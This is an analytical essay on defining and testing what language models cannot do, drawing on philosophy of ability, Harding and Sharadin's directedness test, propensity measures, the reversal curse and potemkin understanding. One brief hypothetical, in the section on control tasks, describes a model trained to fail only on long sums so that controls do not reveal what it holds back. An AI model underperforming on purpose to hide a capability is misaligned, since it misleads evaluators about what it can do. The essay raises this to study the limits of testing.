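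In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela and colleagues limited their River Crossing tests to solvable puzzles and found that models could solve some with more than 100 pairs. Puzzles with that many pairs need a larger boat, which allows a simple repeated pattern, so solving them doesn't show that the models could solve every smaller puzzle. The models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages.

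### Mechanisms that get in the way

Sometimes the obstacle is inside the model. Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on modular addition, the kind used on a clock, where 9 + 5 makes 2. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the network formed a general method for these sums, but answers it had memorised earlier still interfered when it was given new questions. Its scores on new questions improved fully only after further training removed the memorised answers. Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that even a fully trained network can contain several methods for the same sums, and a rough method may interfere with a better one.

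Larger models may have a similar problem with probable text. "Embers of Autoregression" reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly in 51% of cases when the solution was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A tendency to produce likely sentences could be overriding a working method for decoding, though the scores alone can't establish that. Newer reasoning models do much better, but they are still less accurate when the solution is unlikely.

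The direct way to test for interference is to switch off the suspected mechanism and see whether performance improves. If it does, the experimenter may still have created a capability instead of uncovering one. Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that deleting many of the connections in a large network with random parameters, without training the rest, can leave a network that classifies images well. The random network lacked this capability, and the choice of deletions, which was made using labelled images, supplied it. An improvement is much better evidence of an obstacle when it comes from removing a single mechanism that an independent experiment has already identified. Such experiments remain rare for the systems that people use. According to van Duijn and colleagues, the experiments require access to a model's parameters, so most involve small models and narrow tasks.

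### Ideal conditions without a circle

Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence relies on "ideal conditions". If those are just the conditions in which the capability shows, the definition reduces to the claim that a capable system succeeds when it succeeds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same objection to a definition of fragility, where "If the glass were struck then, other things being equal, it would break" seems to mean that it would break unless it didn't. Millière and Rathkopf's test for an irrelevant demand has a milder version of the problem. They ask whether the cause of a failure lies in the parts of the system that explain its successes, so the tester must already have some successes to explain.

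A tester can avoid the circle by using other tasks to choose the conditions. A *control task* makes the same demands as the test but doesn't require the capability in question. For sums of five-digit numbers, one control is to copy a five-digit number, and another is to give the answers to short sums in the required format. Let $\mathcal{B}^*$ contain the admissible conditions under which the system passes every control. The claim that system $S$ lacks the capability under ideal conditions then becomes

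$$\mathcal{B}^* \text{ is not empty, and for every } B \in \mathcal{B}^*,\ p(S,B) < r$$

If $\mathcal{B}^*$ could be empty, the statement would be vacuously true of a system that fails everything, including the controls, just as Carnap's match counted as soluble because it was never put in water. The controls don't need controls of their own. A mask can only hide a success, so a pass shows that nothing was blocking the control task, provided that the tester has ruled out mimics.

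Suppose the tester asks M to copy 12,345. If M returns 2,345, either it has trouble with long numbers in general or the harness is dropping a digit, so the wrong sums aren't evidence of a specific problem with adding. If M copies the number correctly but still answers 2,351 to 12,345 + 20,006, neither the input nor the output limit explains the error. The tester can then ask M to add the columns one at a time. If the sums come out right and the prompt contains none of the answers, M can add long numbers when prompted this way, and the deficit is limited to answering at once.

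Choosing the controls requires some theory of what the task involves, and if that theory is wrong, an obstacle can go unnoticed. The method also cannot detect an obstacle that affects only the test. If developers had trained M to give wrong answers to long sums and to nothing else, M would copy numbers and add short ones perfectly, so the controls would not reveal that anything was being held back.

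## Trying, stated without mental terms

A pupil who spends an arithmetic test drawing horses will score zero, but that doesn't show she can't add. To judge that, her teacher would need to know what she would score if she tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats abilities as related to dispositions like fragility but nominally distinct from them. The most obvious difference is trying, which a glass doesn't have to do to break. If a claim about what a language model can do also depends on what it would do if it tried, then "cannot add" implicitly relies on a mental term and fails even the weak demand.

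### The man who cannot take a red sweet

Philosophers call the teacher's idea the *conditional analysis* of ability:

$$x \text{ can do } X \iff \text{if } x \text{ tried to do } X,\ x \text{ would do } X$$

G. E. Moore proposed a version with "chose" in 1912, in a discussion of free will. Critics pointed out that people do many things without first choosing to, and later versions mostly used "tried".

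Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in 1968. Suppose a host offers a bowl of red sweets to a man with a pathological aversion to them. The bowl is within reach and nothing is wrong with his arm, so he would get a sweet if he tried to take one. But he can't bring himself to try, and he can't take one without trying. So he can't take a red sweet, although the analysis implies that he can.

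The obvious repair, adding that he must also be able to try, puts "able" back into the definition of ability. Applying the analysis again to "able to try" only yields "he would try if he tried to try". In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) discuss a newer view on which an ability is a disposition to do something when one tries to do it. They argue that it shares some of the old analysis's problems.

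Lehrer's case shows that the conditional isn't sufficient for an ability. People reporting a deficit usually infer "it can't" from "it would fail if it tried", and his objection doesn't affect that inference. But it does mean the analysis doesn't cover one kind of deficit, in which the system never gets as far as trying.

### Outputs directed at a task

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* is the most developed attempt to adapt the conditional analysis to language models. They begin with the definition they think most practitioners use, which is essentially the one given earlier. They object that a model can give right answers by coincidence.

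One of their examples is BERT, an early language model from Google that scored well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another. McCoy and colleagues found in 2019 that three crude rules largely explained its scores. One rule was that a conclusion follows if it shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on new examples where the rules gave the wrong answer.

Harding and Sharadin therefore add a condition. On their account, a model can do a task if and only if there are background conditions under which it reliably succeeds across the questions when its output is "best explained by its being directed at" doing the task. They call such an output a case of trying, but only for convenience, and say that nothing depends on whether it really counts as trying.

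A good explanation allows one to predict what would have happened if things had been different. Harding and Sharadin use this to turn the condition into a behavioural test. An output counts as directed at a task if it meets two requirements:

1. The output changes when the tester makes a change to the input that is relevant to the task.
2. The output stays the same when the tester makes a change that is irrelevant to the task.

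The output doesn't have to be correct, so a model can try and fail.

They illustrate the test with the question "What is 23 + 34?" An ordinary model answers 57. It will also answer 57 if the prompt tells it to output 57 whatever the question is, and it may do so if the prompt tells it to output a random number between 50 and 60. The answer is correct in all three cases, but the model appears to be adding only in the first. The table shows the expected results of a relevant change (24 in place of 23) and an irrelevant one ("plus" in place of "+").

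| Instruction before the question | Original answer | With 24 for 23 | With "plus" for "+" | Directed at adding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| Output 57 whatever the question | 57 | 57 | 57 | No, fails the first requirement |
| Output a random number from 50 to 60 | 57 | Probably not 57 | Probably not 57 | No, fails the second requirement |

The random answers will usually meet the first requirement by chance, so the test needs the second. One rewording is not quite enough, because a model that picked evenly among the eleven numbers would repeat 57 one time in eleven. With three rewordings, it would repeat 57 every time in only about one in 1,300 attempts. A tester can also check the rival explanation directly by changing the 57 in the second instruction to another number and seeing whether the answer changes to match.

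The model that drops the carry answers 75 to 47 + 38, 76 to 48 + 38, and 75 again when the first question is reworded. The test sensibly classifies these answers as attempts at addition, so the errors count against the model. If a model gives the same refusal whichever poison a user asks about, the refusal isn't an attempt, because it stays the same when a relevant part of the question changes. The tester has distinguished failing from refusing without using a mental word for either.

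### The protocol

Harding and Sharadin turn the account into an evaluation procedure:

1. Decide what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions.
3. Put every question to the model under each set.
4. Apply a test for directedness, fixed in advance, to each output, and throw away the outputs that fail it.
5. Conclude that the model can do the task if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain. Otherwise conclude that it can't.

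For a system $S$ under conditions $B$, $t(S,B)$ is the share of questions whose outputs survive step 4, and $c(S,B)$ is the share of those outputs that are correct. This definition compares $c(S,B)$ with the standard $r$, whereas the earlier one used the share of all questions answered correctly.

The change helps describe what different prompts do. Harding and Sharadin suggest that worked examples help partly by getting a model to attempt the right task, which raises $t$, while asking for intermediate steps raises $c$. One could check this on Hardt's nested clauses, where GPT-4 did badly at the deepest level without examples. If its wrong answers changed with the nouns in the clause the question was about, but not with the question's wording, it was already attempting the task. If they didn't change with those nouns, it was doing something else, such as reporting a different clause.

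They also apply the distinction to training on people's ratings, which makes a model much less likely to produce hate speech. They argue that this training mostly lowers $t$ and leaves $c$ alone. The training makes small changes compared with the earlier training, a little further training undoes it, and some prompts get around it. If a perfect filter screens the model's outputs instead, they say the model keeps its general ability but the system of model and filter lacks it, which is a case of masking.

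Harding and Sharadin hope the new condition will also exclude rigged prompts, in which the model just repeats information the tester has supplied. It excludes a prompt that gives away a single answer, but not one that contains the whole table of 8,100 sums, because the answers of a model that looked them up in the table would change with the numbers but not with the wording.

### When no attempts remain

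A program that prints "hello" in reply to everything produces no output directed at adding, so step 4 discards all its outputs. The conditional "whenever its output is directed at adding, the sum is right" then has no exceptions, and the program seems to count as able to add, which is the same problem that Carnap's match raised.

Harding and Sharadin discuss a related case in which training on people's ratings works so well that no prompt could ever get a model to attempt hate speech. They think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability, but "if it tried, it would succeed" might still be true. They recognise this as the old objection to the conditional analysis, with the model in place of the man in the sweets example. They also doubt whether the conditional has a definite truth value, because their notion of trying is so thin.

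Harding and Sharadin's suggested amendment comes from work by Mandelkern and colleagues on human abilities. On that account, a person can do X if some action is *practically available* to her such that, if she tried to do it, she would typically do X. For a language model, Harding and Sharadin propose to measure availability by the probability the model assigns to the strings of text that would count as the action. This removes the mental word from "able to try". An action is available to the extent that the model is likely to perform it, so the perfectly trained model and the program that prints "hello" both lack the ability. They offer the amendment "if required" and don't build it into the protocol.

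What they say about discarded outputs is more cautious. The evidence is better the more questions the model attempts, and testers should be wary of crediting a model with an ability when it attempts only a very narrow range. In such cases it may be appropriate to look at the model's internal states as well. This is good advice, but it concerns how much to trust a result, and a definition has to give a result even when $t$ is zero. The simplest way to supply one is to set a minimum share of attempts, $m$:

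$$S \text{ can do the task} \iff \text{for some } B \in \mathcal{B},\ t(S,B) \ge m \text{ and } c(S,B) \ge r$$

A system can then fall short in two ways. It may make enough attempts under some conditions but get too many of them wrong in every such condition, or it may not make enough attempts under any conditions. With $m$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0.99, a model that refused half the questions could still count as able, while the "hello" program couldn't. Neither description contains a mental word. But the second covers both the perfectly trained model and the "hello" program, which an engineer would want to tell apart. Harding and Sharadin also treat success after a small amount of extra training as indirect evidence that the original model had the ability, although they count the retrained model as a new one.

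### How discarding can hide a deficit

M, the model that ignores all but the last four digits of each number, causes a different problem. When asked for 12,345 + 20,006, it answers 2,351. If the tester changes 12,345 to 22,345, M still answers 2,351, although the correct sum has changed. Changing the first digit of either number has no effect on M's answer, but changing any of the other eight digits does.

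If the tester requires every change of digit to matter, the protocol discards all of M's answers to long sums, which make up 99% of the pairs from 0 to 99,999. M gets the remaining 1% right, so at step 5 the tester concludes that M can add. M's deficit is its insensitivity to leading digits, but the protocol counts that insensitivity as a sign that M wasn't trying. If the tester requires only that most changes of digit matter, M's long sums count as attempts and M fails 99% of the time. Harding and Sharadin's behavioural test doesn't specify how many changes to the input may leave the output the same. The warning about narrow ranges would apply to the stricter version, and requiring a minimum share of attempts would prevent the wrong conclusion. But the tester would then report that M doesn't attempt long sums, when it is more natural to say that M gets them wrong.

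Applying their definition directly, without the behavioural test, gives a worse result. They say one explanation of an output is better than another if it predicts better across changed circumstances. "M is directed at clipped addition" predicts every answer M gives, whereas "M is directed at addition" predicts 1% of them if one takes it to predict correct sums. So M is never trying to add, and is instead succeeding at clipped addition. Kripke's objection about systematic error therefore applies too. One can avoid this by comparing addition only with rivals chosen beforehand, such as repeating a number or guessing. That is reasonable in practice, but it leaves the choice of rivals to the tester.

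### Who decides which changes are relevant

A relevant change, for Harding and Sharadin, alters the question, and an irrelevant one alters the input while leaving the question inside it unchanged. Read literally, the first half is too broad. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 alters the question, but a perfect adder will answer 57 both times and so fail the first requirement. The tester should count a change as relevant only if it alters the correct answer. With the standard $g$ from before, which fixes the right answer to each question $q$, a change from $q$ to $q'$ is relevant if

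$$g(q) \neq g(q')$$

A short program can check this for sums, so the tester doesn't need to understand addition. For film reviews, another of Harding and Sharadin's examples, a reader has to judge whether replacing "slow" with "unhurried" makes a negative review positive. Testers need the same understanding to mark the answers, so the test for directedness requires little beyond what the success condition already did.

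The second requirement creates a problem because ignoring a change of wording is a separate ability, which a model may lack. Suppose a model adds perfectly when it sees "+" but treats "plus" as an instruction to list the numbers. Its answer changes with the wording, so by this test it wasn't adding even when it saw "+". Harding and Sharadin partly allow for this by admitting only changes that the model could encounter in use. If every user types "+", the tester can leave out "plus".

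For some tasks there may be no irrelevant changes. Harding and Sharadin accept that almost any change to a text may matter to its translation, so the second requirement can't be applied. They also admit that it is hard to say how much rewording rules out a memorised answer.

### What the test leaves undecided

Harding and Sharadin don't claim that their behavioural test is the only way to apply the definition or that it is always adequate. It can't distinguish two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all background conditions, and they think "genuine" understanding of meaning and mere sensitivity to which words occur together may be such a pair. More generally, behaviour never fully determines which explanation is best, and testers can't make the assumptions about a language model that they make about another person.

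Suppose the model trained to get long sums wrong always gives the true sum plus one. Its answer changes with the numbers but not with the wording of the question, so the test classifies it as trying to add and failing. A model with a simple fault in its method could give the same answers. The test can distinguish both models from one that refuses or guesses, but not from each other. Harding and Sharadin say that deciding which explanation is best may require intervening on what happens inside the model.

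Whether the account avoids mental terms depends on which part of it one treats as the definition. The behavioural test mentions only inputs and outputs, so it meets the weak demand. It is less clear that the phrase "directed at" avoids mental terms. Philosophers disagree about whether explanations by goals can be reduced to explanations by causes, and if so, to which causes. Some appeal to a history of selection, as Millikan did with the hoverflies, and others to beliefs, desires or intentions. Harding and Sharadin leave this open, saying only that their condition is close to the view, associated with Daniel Dennett, that ascribing goals is a tool for prediction. If beliefs and desires turn out to be essential, the account needs mental terms after all. The only sure way to exclude them is to adopt the behavioural test as the definition and accept its mistakes.

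### Measuring what a system tends to do

One could instead give up asking whether a particular output was an attempt, and measure a system's tendencies alongside its capabilities. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, do this for what they call *propensities*, which are systematic tendencies to behave in certain ways, such as taking risks. They start with a standard formula from the theory of human testing. If a system has capability $\theta$ and a question has difficulty $b$, the probability of success is

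$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $a$ determines how steeply success rises. More capability never hurts. But a system can have too much or too little of a tendency, so each question gets a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$:

$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a'(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a'(b_u-\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the strength of the tendency, $h$ is half the distance between the limits, $a' = a + e^{1/h} - 1$, and $A = \sigma(a'h)^{-2}$. These adjustments make success certain at the midpoint and about 50% likely at either limit. As the upper limit goes to infinity, the second formula becomes the first, so a capability is the special case in which the tendency cannot be too strong.

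In one test question, a buyer has to choose between a red car that does 19.2 miles per gallon, a blue one that does 14.9 and a yellow one that does 21.2. On a scale from −3 (always blue) to +3 (always red), the limits are −2 and +2. With $a = 1$, the formula gives a system at 0 a probability of 1 of choosing the yellow car. At +2 the probability is 0.54, and at +3 it is 0.17. A system at +3 could have compared the three figures correctly and still got the question wrong.

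Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote roughly 350 questions for each of four tendencies: favouring red over blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. They kept the questions easy so that failures would reflect tendencies more than lack of capability, and had GPT-4.1 assign the limits using written scales. They then tested twelve models with prompts asking for each level from −3 to +3, and estimated $\theta$ as the value that made the observed right and wrong answers most probable.

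The models mostly followed the prompts. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and tendency. The exception was seeking company, for which only four of the twelve models reached 0.9.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also checked whether tendencies help predict failures on other tests. They trained a program to predict which of 360 questions a model would get right, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text. Using 18 kinds of capability demand, the program averaged 0.673 under neutral prompts, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the limits for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge raised this to 0.689. On six existing benchmarks, adding tendencies made no significant difference when the program had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, but improved predictions by 0.019 on benchmarks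 it hadn't trained on. Both gains are small, though the second is statistically significant ($p = 0.0068$).

The formulas contain no mental words, but the scales do, since they describe how far a task permits a "preference". The colour scale could instead use the number of miles per gallon that a system gives up to choose red. The scale for giving opinions beyond one's knowledge is harder to translate because it refers to what the system doesn't know.

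In principle, the two kinds of measurement could separate "cannot" from "does not". If a system fails a question whose difficulty is well below its measured capability, and its tendency is outside the limits, then the tendency is the likely cause. A tester could check this by using a prompt to move the tendency inside the limits and seeing whether the system then succeeds. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues don't classify individual failures this way, and doing so would require capability measurements that the tendency hadn't distorted.

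Distortion can also occur in the other direction. One question offers a certain \$500, a certain \$400, or a 75.2% chance of \$515. The gamble is worth only about \$387 on average, but a model that can't work this out might choose it because 515 is the largest number, and the formula would score that choice as a taste for risk. Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, scored −2.79 for risk without any prompt, close to the risk-seeking extreme. When prompted to have no preference either way, it scored 1.33, on the cautious side, though the formula fitted those answers poorly.

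The same model never scored above zero for giving opinions beyond its knowledge, even when prompted for the maximum. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues say this indicates either too little capability to follow the prompts or genuine resistance. When prompted for +3 on the other scales, the model reached 1.80 for preferring red over blue and 3.30 for avoiding risk, but only 0.61 for seeking company. So it can follow such prompts for some tendencies, which counts against a general inability. But a narrower inability would produce the same scores as resistance to the prompts about giving opinions.

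## What "it does not understand" says about behaviour

People who say that a language model does not understand carrying, or rhyme, or contract law have usually seen it get something wrong. Critics sometimes reply that the phrase is circular. They may be objecting to how the speaker defines "understand", uses it to explain the failures, or chose the test. Each can be a real fault, but each also has a harmless version.

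### Defining one word by another

A dictionary that explains "understand" as "grasp" and "grasp" as "understand" doesn't help anyone who knows neither word, but a definition can repeat the word it defines and still be usable. The philosophers Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap's revision theory treats a definition as a rule for revising guesses. One guesses which things the word applies to, uses that guess to work out which things satisfy the definition, and takes the result as the next guess.

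If a dictionary defines "understand" and "grasp" in terms of each other, its definitions are consistent with a model both understanding and grasping addition, and also with it doing neither. They can't correct either guess, so they establish only that the two words apply to the same cases.

Now suppose that a system understands the addition of $n$-digit numbers if and only if it reliably gets their sums right and, where $n$ is more than 1, also understands the addition of numbers with one digit fewer. "Understands" appears on both sides of this definition. Whatever we first guess about which lengths M, the model that ignores all but the last four digits of each number, understands, the definition counts it as understanding one-digit addition after one round of revision, two-digit addition after two, and four-digit addition after four. From the first round on, M counts as not understanding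 five-digit addition, because it gets those sums wrong. The circularity is harmless, and we can remove it by writing "reliably gets sums right at every length up to $n$ digits".

The dictionary's circular definitions also stop being a problem once either word is linked to something else. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) report that many philosophers explain understanding as "seeing" or "grasping" how things are connected. James Woodward, a philosopher of science, explains these metaphors in terms of the ability to answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" On that reading, a model that does not grasp how levers work gives wrong answers when asked what would happen if the load were heavier or further from the fulcrum. A tester can check those answers with a formula.

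### Explaining failures by themselves

In *There Must be Some Misunderstanding*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses image generators that put elephants in pictures that were supposed to have none. He takes such examples to show that these systems "don't deeply understand their inputs". If the elephants are the only evidence that the systems lack understanding, then the lack of understanding doesn't explain the elephants, just as a "dormitive virtue" doesn't explain why opium puts people to sleep.

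It can be legitimate to infer a cause from its effects. A doctor can infer an infection from a fever and then explain the fever by the infection, because the infection has other consequences that a laboratory can check. Such an explanation is viciously circular only if the supposed cause predicts nothing beyond the failures that led someone to propose it.

Marcus also offers a narrower diagnosis, that the systems have a problem with negation. This predicts failures on requests that have nothing to do with elephants, and he reports a similar failure on his first and only try with different words. One try is weak evidence, but a success would have counted against the diagnosis. "Don't deeply understand" is compatible with either result unless someone says what deep understanding would have produced.

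Marcus accepts that the failure doesn't always recur and that a clever user can avoid it, but replies that what matters is whether the systems "reliably deliver what they are asked for". This is different from claiming that they cannot do the task, which a single reliable prompt would refute. He is complaining about the share of ordinary requests that go wrong, which is a well-defined deficit once someone specifies which requests are ordinary.

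### Choosing the test by its results

Someone who is already sure whether any language model understands anything can dismiss test results that contradict that view, calling a test too easy if a model passes or unfair if it fails. Such a person counts a test as valid only if its results match what they already believed.

We have to rely on some earlier judgements. Nobody would trust a thermometer that read higher in ice than in boiling water. But once a thermometer gets the clear cases right, we can use it to correct our judgement in others. It can show, for example, that a metal railing is no colder than the wooden door beside it, although it feels colder. Chen and colleagues use a clear case in this way when they ask that any account of understanding explain what, "if anything", is deficient about a table of stored answers. The words "if anything" leave open the possibility that nothing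 is.

The practice is unsound when no result could change the tester's mind. She can guard against this by writing down in advance which scores would change it.

### A grader who lacks the concept

One way to detect a circular definition is to give the specification to a grader who lacks the concept and see whether she can mark the answers. Someone who has never heard of a haiku can check for three lines of five, seven and five syllables, but she can't apply the rule "mark it wrong if the poet has no idea what a haiku is". A specification of "does not understand carrying" passes if the grader never has to decide whether the model understood. She may still read, count and use an answer key, so this check is weaker than the strong demand, which bars any reliance on the grader's own understanding.

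The experiment in *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) passes this check. Researchers falsified definitions of software terms and recorded whether models accepted them. One original said that a standby element takes over when a failure occurs "in a primary element", and the falsified version left out those four words. The grader only needs to know which definitions the researchers changed. There were 69 falsified definitions that every model accepted, and another 78 that both reasoning models accepted but at least one of the other models rejected. Sometimes a model mentioned the problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

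A specification that passes the check isn't necessarily a good one. The study suggests that some of the missing information was peripheral, and a human engineer might also accept the shorter definition as close enough. The check also can't detect an empty explanation or a biased choice of test, because those faults lie in how people use the marks.

### "A is B" without "B is A"

The *reversal curse* is one of the most precise deficits reported in language models. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time", and Uriah Hawthorne, composer of "Abyssal Melodies", and fine-tuned GPT-3 on sentences about them. For 30 facts the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it always came after. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases. Other facts appeared in both orders, to help the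 model learn the pattern that facts can be stated in either order. The researchers then used new wordings to ask for the description given the name and the name given the description.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The researchers counted only exact matches, which partly explains the 50%, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. Exact matching could also have hidden a weak tendency towards the right name. They therefore tested, for the facts with the name first, whether

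$$\log P(\text{correct name} \mid \text{description}) > \log P(\text{random name} \mid \text{description})$$

In twelve training runs across four sizes of model, they found no significant difference.

Models trained on "A is B" often fail to produce "B is A", which is called the reversal curse. But when Berglund and colleagues put the sentence in the prompt instead of the training text, GPT-3 models of every size reversed it with 97% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that a failure to understand logical deduction doesn't explain the curse. The natural mental diagnosis is that the models don't understand that the two sentences state the same fact. Here that diagnosis did predict something further, but it wrongly predicted that the models would also fail with the sentence in the prompt.

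An accurate statement of the deficit mentions the model's training, because a model that never saw the sentence also can't say who composed "Abyssal Melodies". These models are distinctive because training on a fact in one order gives them no tendency to produce it in the other. This is a disposition to acquire, or fail to acquire, other dispositions, and it belongs to the training method as much as to any one model.

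The evidence from real celebrities is weaker. GPT-4 named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, yielding 1,573 parent-child pairs. Given the parent's name, it named the celebrity in only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten tries counted as a success. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. The researchers didn't know what was in GPT-4's training text, and its developers may have trained it to avoid revealing information about individuals. Llama models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

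Later work has narrowed the claim. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) traces the problem to left-to-right training, in which "A is B" directly rewards predicting B from A but not A from B. Changing the training helps:

- *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy for GLM, a model with a different training objective, on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%.
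- Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on text in both directions, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. With the same amount of computation, these models did far better at reversal than ordinary ones.
- Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept the left-to-right method and changed only the training data. A model with a billion parameters went from near zero to 50%.

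It is false that language models can't reverse facts. A narrower claim has held up much better, that a left-to-right model trained only on facts stated in one direction scores near zero when tested on them in the other. Berglund and colleagues had warned that some setting they hadn't found might avoid the reversal curse.

A sceptic might say that a repaired model still doesn't understand that it is dealing with one fact. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) offers some support, finding little evidence of a single representation for each fact in models whose training had made them better at reversing facts. The results were consistent with the models storing the two directions separately.

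One could turn this into a claim about behaviour by changing one direction and testing the other. Suppose a repaired model names Bob as Alice's husband and Alice as Bob's wife, and is then trained further on the fact that Alice has left Bob and married Carl. If it now names Carl as Alice's husband but still names Alice as Bob's wife, the two entries are separate in a way that users could notice. Berglund and colleagues cite an experiment by Meng and others in which edits to a model's stored facts did not carry over to the reverse direction.

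### Right definitions, wrong uses

OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme when asked. But when asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, and when asked about the result, it said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call such failures *potemkins*, after the sham Potemkin villages. They argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it that way and make the same mistake in every haiku they write.

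For any concept, let $\mathcal{X}$ be the set of relevant strings, such as possible definitions and examples. An *interpretation* is a function $f:\mathcal{X}\to\{0,1\}$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct one. Let $\mathcal{F}_h$ be the set of interpretations that humans can have. A *keystone* is a minimal set $S\subseteq\mathcal{X}$ such that, for every $f\in\mathcal{F}_h$,

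$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \ \Rightarrow\ f=f^*$$

A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets everything in a keystone right but $f\neq f^*$.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones, asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then asked each model to use the concepts it had defined correctly by classifying examples, producing new ones, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. The "potemkin rate", which is based on the share of wrong answers, was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. The classifying figure is doubled so that guessing scores 1, so about 28% of those answers were wrong.

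In another test, models produced an example or a non-example of a concept and then judged it in a separate query. They contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, which gives an average incoherence score of 0.22 because the score is again doubled. OpenAI's o3-mini scored only 0.03 and GPT-4o scored 0.64. In an automated procedure based on an existing benchmark, models wrote, answered and graded related questions. Their grades were unexpected in 31% of cases, a doubled rate of 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. It is a lower bound on misunderstanding only if every unexpected grade is due to misunderstanding rather than a slip.

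Slips are a problem for the formal definition too. A person who defines "haiku" correctly but miscounts the syllables of one poem has misclassified a string. If that error counts as part of her interpretation, defining the term correctly isn't a keystone even for people. If it is excused as a lapse of performance, the same allowance should apply to models. The researchers also tried larger keystones, which added correct classifications to the definition, and found only modest gains. But they measured success on ten further questions, and a system that gets each question right 90% of the time will get all ten right only 35% of the time.

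The mental vocabulary in this account turns out to be removable. "Misunderstand" occurs in the motivation, but $f$ can simply be the answers that a system gives, and $\mathcal{F}_h$ matters only because it links people's answers to one another. The deficit can be written as

$$P_{\text{models}}(\text{right use} \mid \text{right definition}) \;<\; P_{\text{people}}(\text{right use} \mid \text{right definition})$$

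A grader can estimate both sides without deciding who understands the concepts. Mancoridis and colleagues measured only the left-hand side. They claim that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make these mistakes, but they support this with examples of the mistakes and didn't test people. But a student who can recite the definition of a sunk cost may well fail to spot one.

The success conditions also vary. A program graded the game theory examples that models produced, so those answers pass the check with an ignorant grader. For the biases, behavioural scientists judged whether Reddit posts showed a given bias, which is a judgement about the writers' states of mind. The bias part therefore meets the weak demand but not the middle one.

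### Sorting two shuffled proofs

*Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”* (November 2025), a post by the AI safety researcher John Wentworth, makes a complaint that is harder to specify. He compares a language model to someone with a bag of photographs, each showing a small piece of a map. The model can chain together three or four pieces to answer a question but never assembles the whole map, so it wouldn't detect that the pieces couldn't fit together. He gives the example of mathematical proofs in which a model defines a symbol one way and later uses it in an incompatible way.

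A commenter on the post suggested a test. Take two proofs that use the same letters, shuffle their sentences together, and ask a model to reconstruct both. A very short case might look like this:

1. So $ab$ is odd.
2. Let $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$.
3. Then $ab = 2(2km + k + m) + 1$.
4. So $a + b$ is even.
5. Let $a = 2k + 1$ and $b = 2m + 1$.
6. Then $a + b = 2(k + m)$.

Sentences 2, 6 and 4 prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, and 5, 3 and 1 prove that the product of two odd numbers is odd. To sort them, one has to keep track of which $a$ each sentence is about. There are ten ways to split six sentences into two groups of three, so guessing works one time in ten. With ten sentences in each proof, there are 92,378 ways.

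The specification's *stimulus* could then be a shuffled list of twenty sentences from two newly written proofs that use the same letters for different things. The tester leaves out sentences, such as "The claim follows", that would fit both proofs. The *response* would be two lists of sentence numbers. The *success condition* would be that the lists match the original proofs, in either order, which a short program can check. The model would have the deficit if its success rate stayed below $r$ under every admissible set of background conditions.

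The result would be more informative if the tester repeated the test with letters in the second proof that the first doesn't use. A model that also fails this easier version may have trouble with the format or the length, whereas one that fails only with shared letters has the problem Wentworth describes. Mathematicians should also take the test, since several commenters objected that people are inconsistent too. One commenter recalled a player who advised building something in a game "as soon as possible" and then put it near the bottom of his own list.

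Wentworth thinks larger models can assemble larger consistent pieces. The tester should therefore report the length at which each model starts to fail, rather than a single verdict. The commenter asked whether models would improve unusually slowly at this task compared with other tasks that take people equally long. Unusually slow improvement would be a deficit relative to the models' other capabilities. This is a stronger claim than saying that a model fails at some length, since everyone does.

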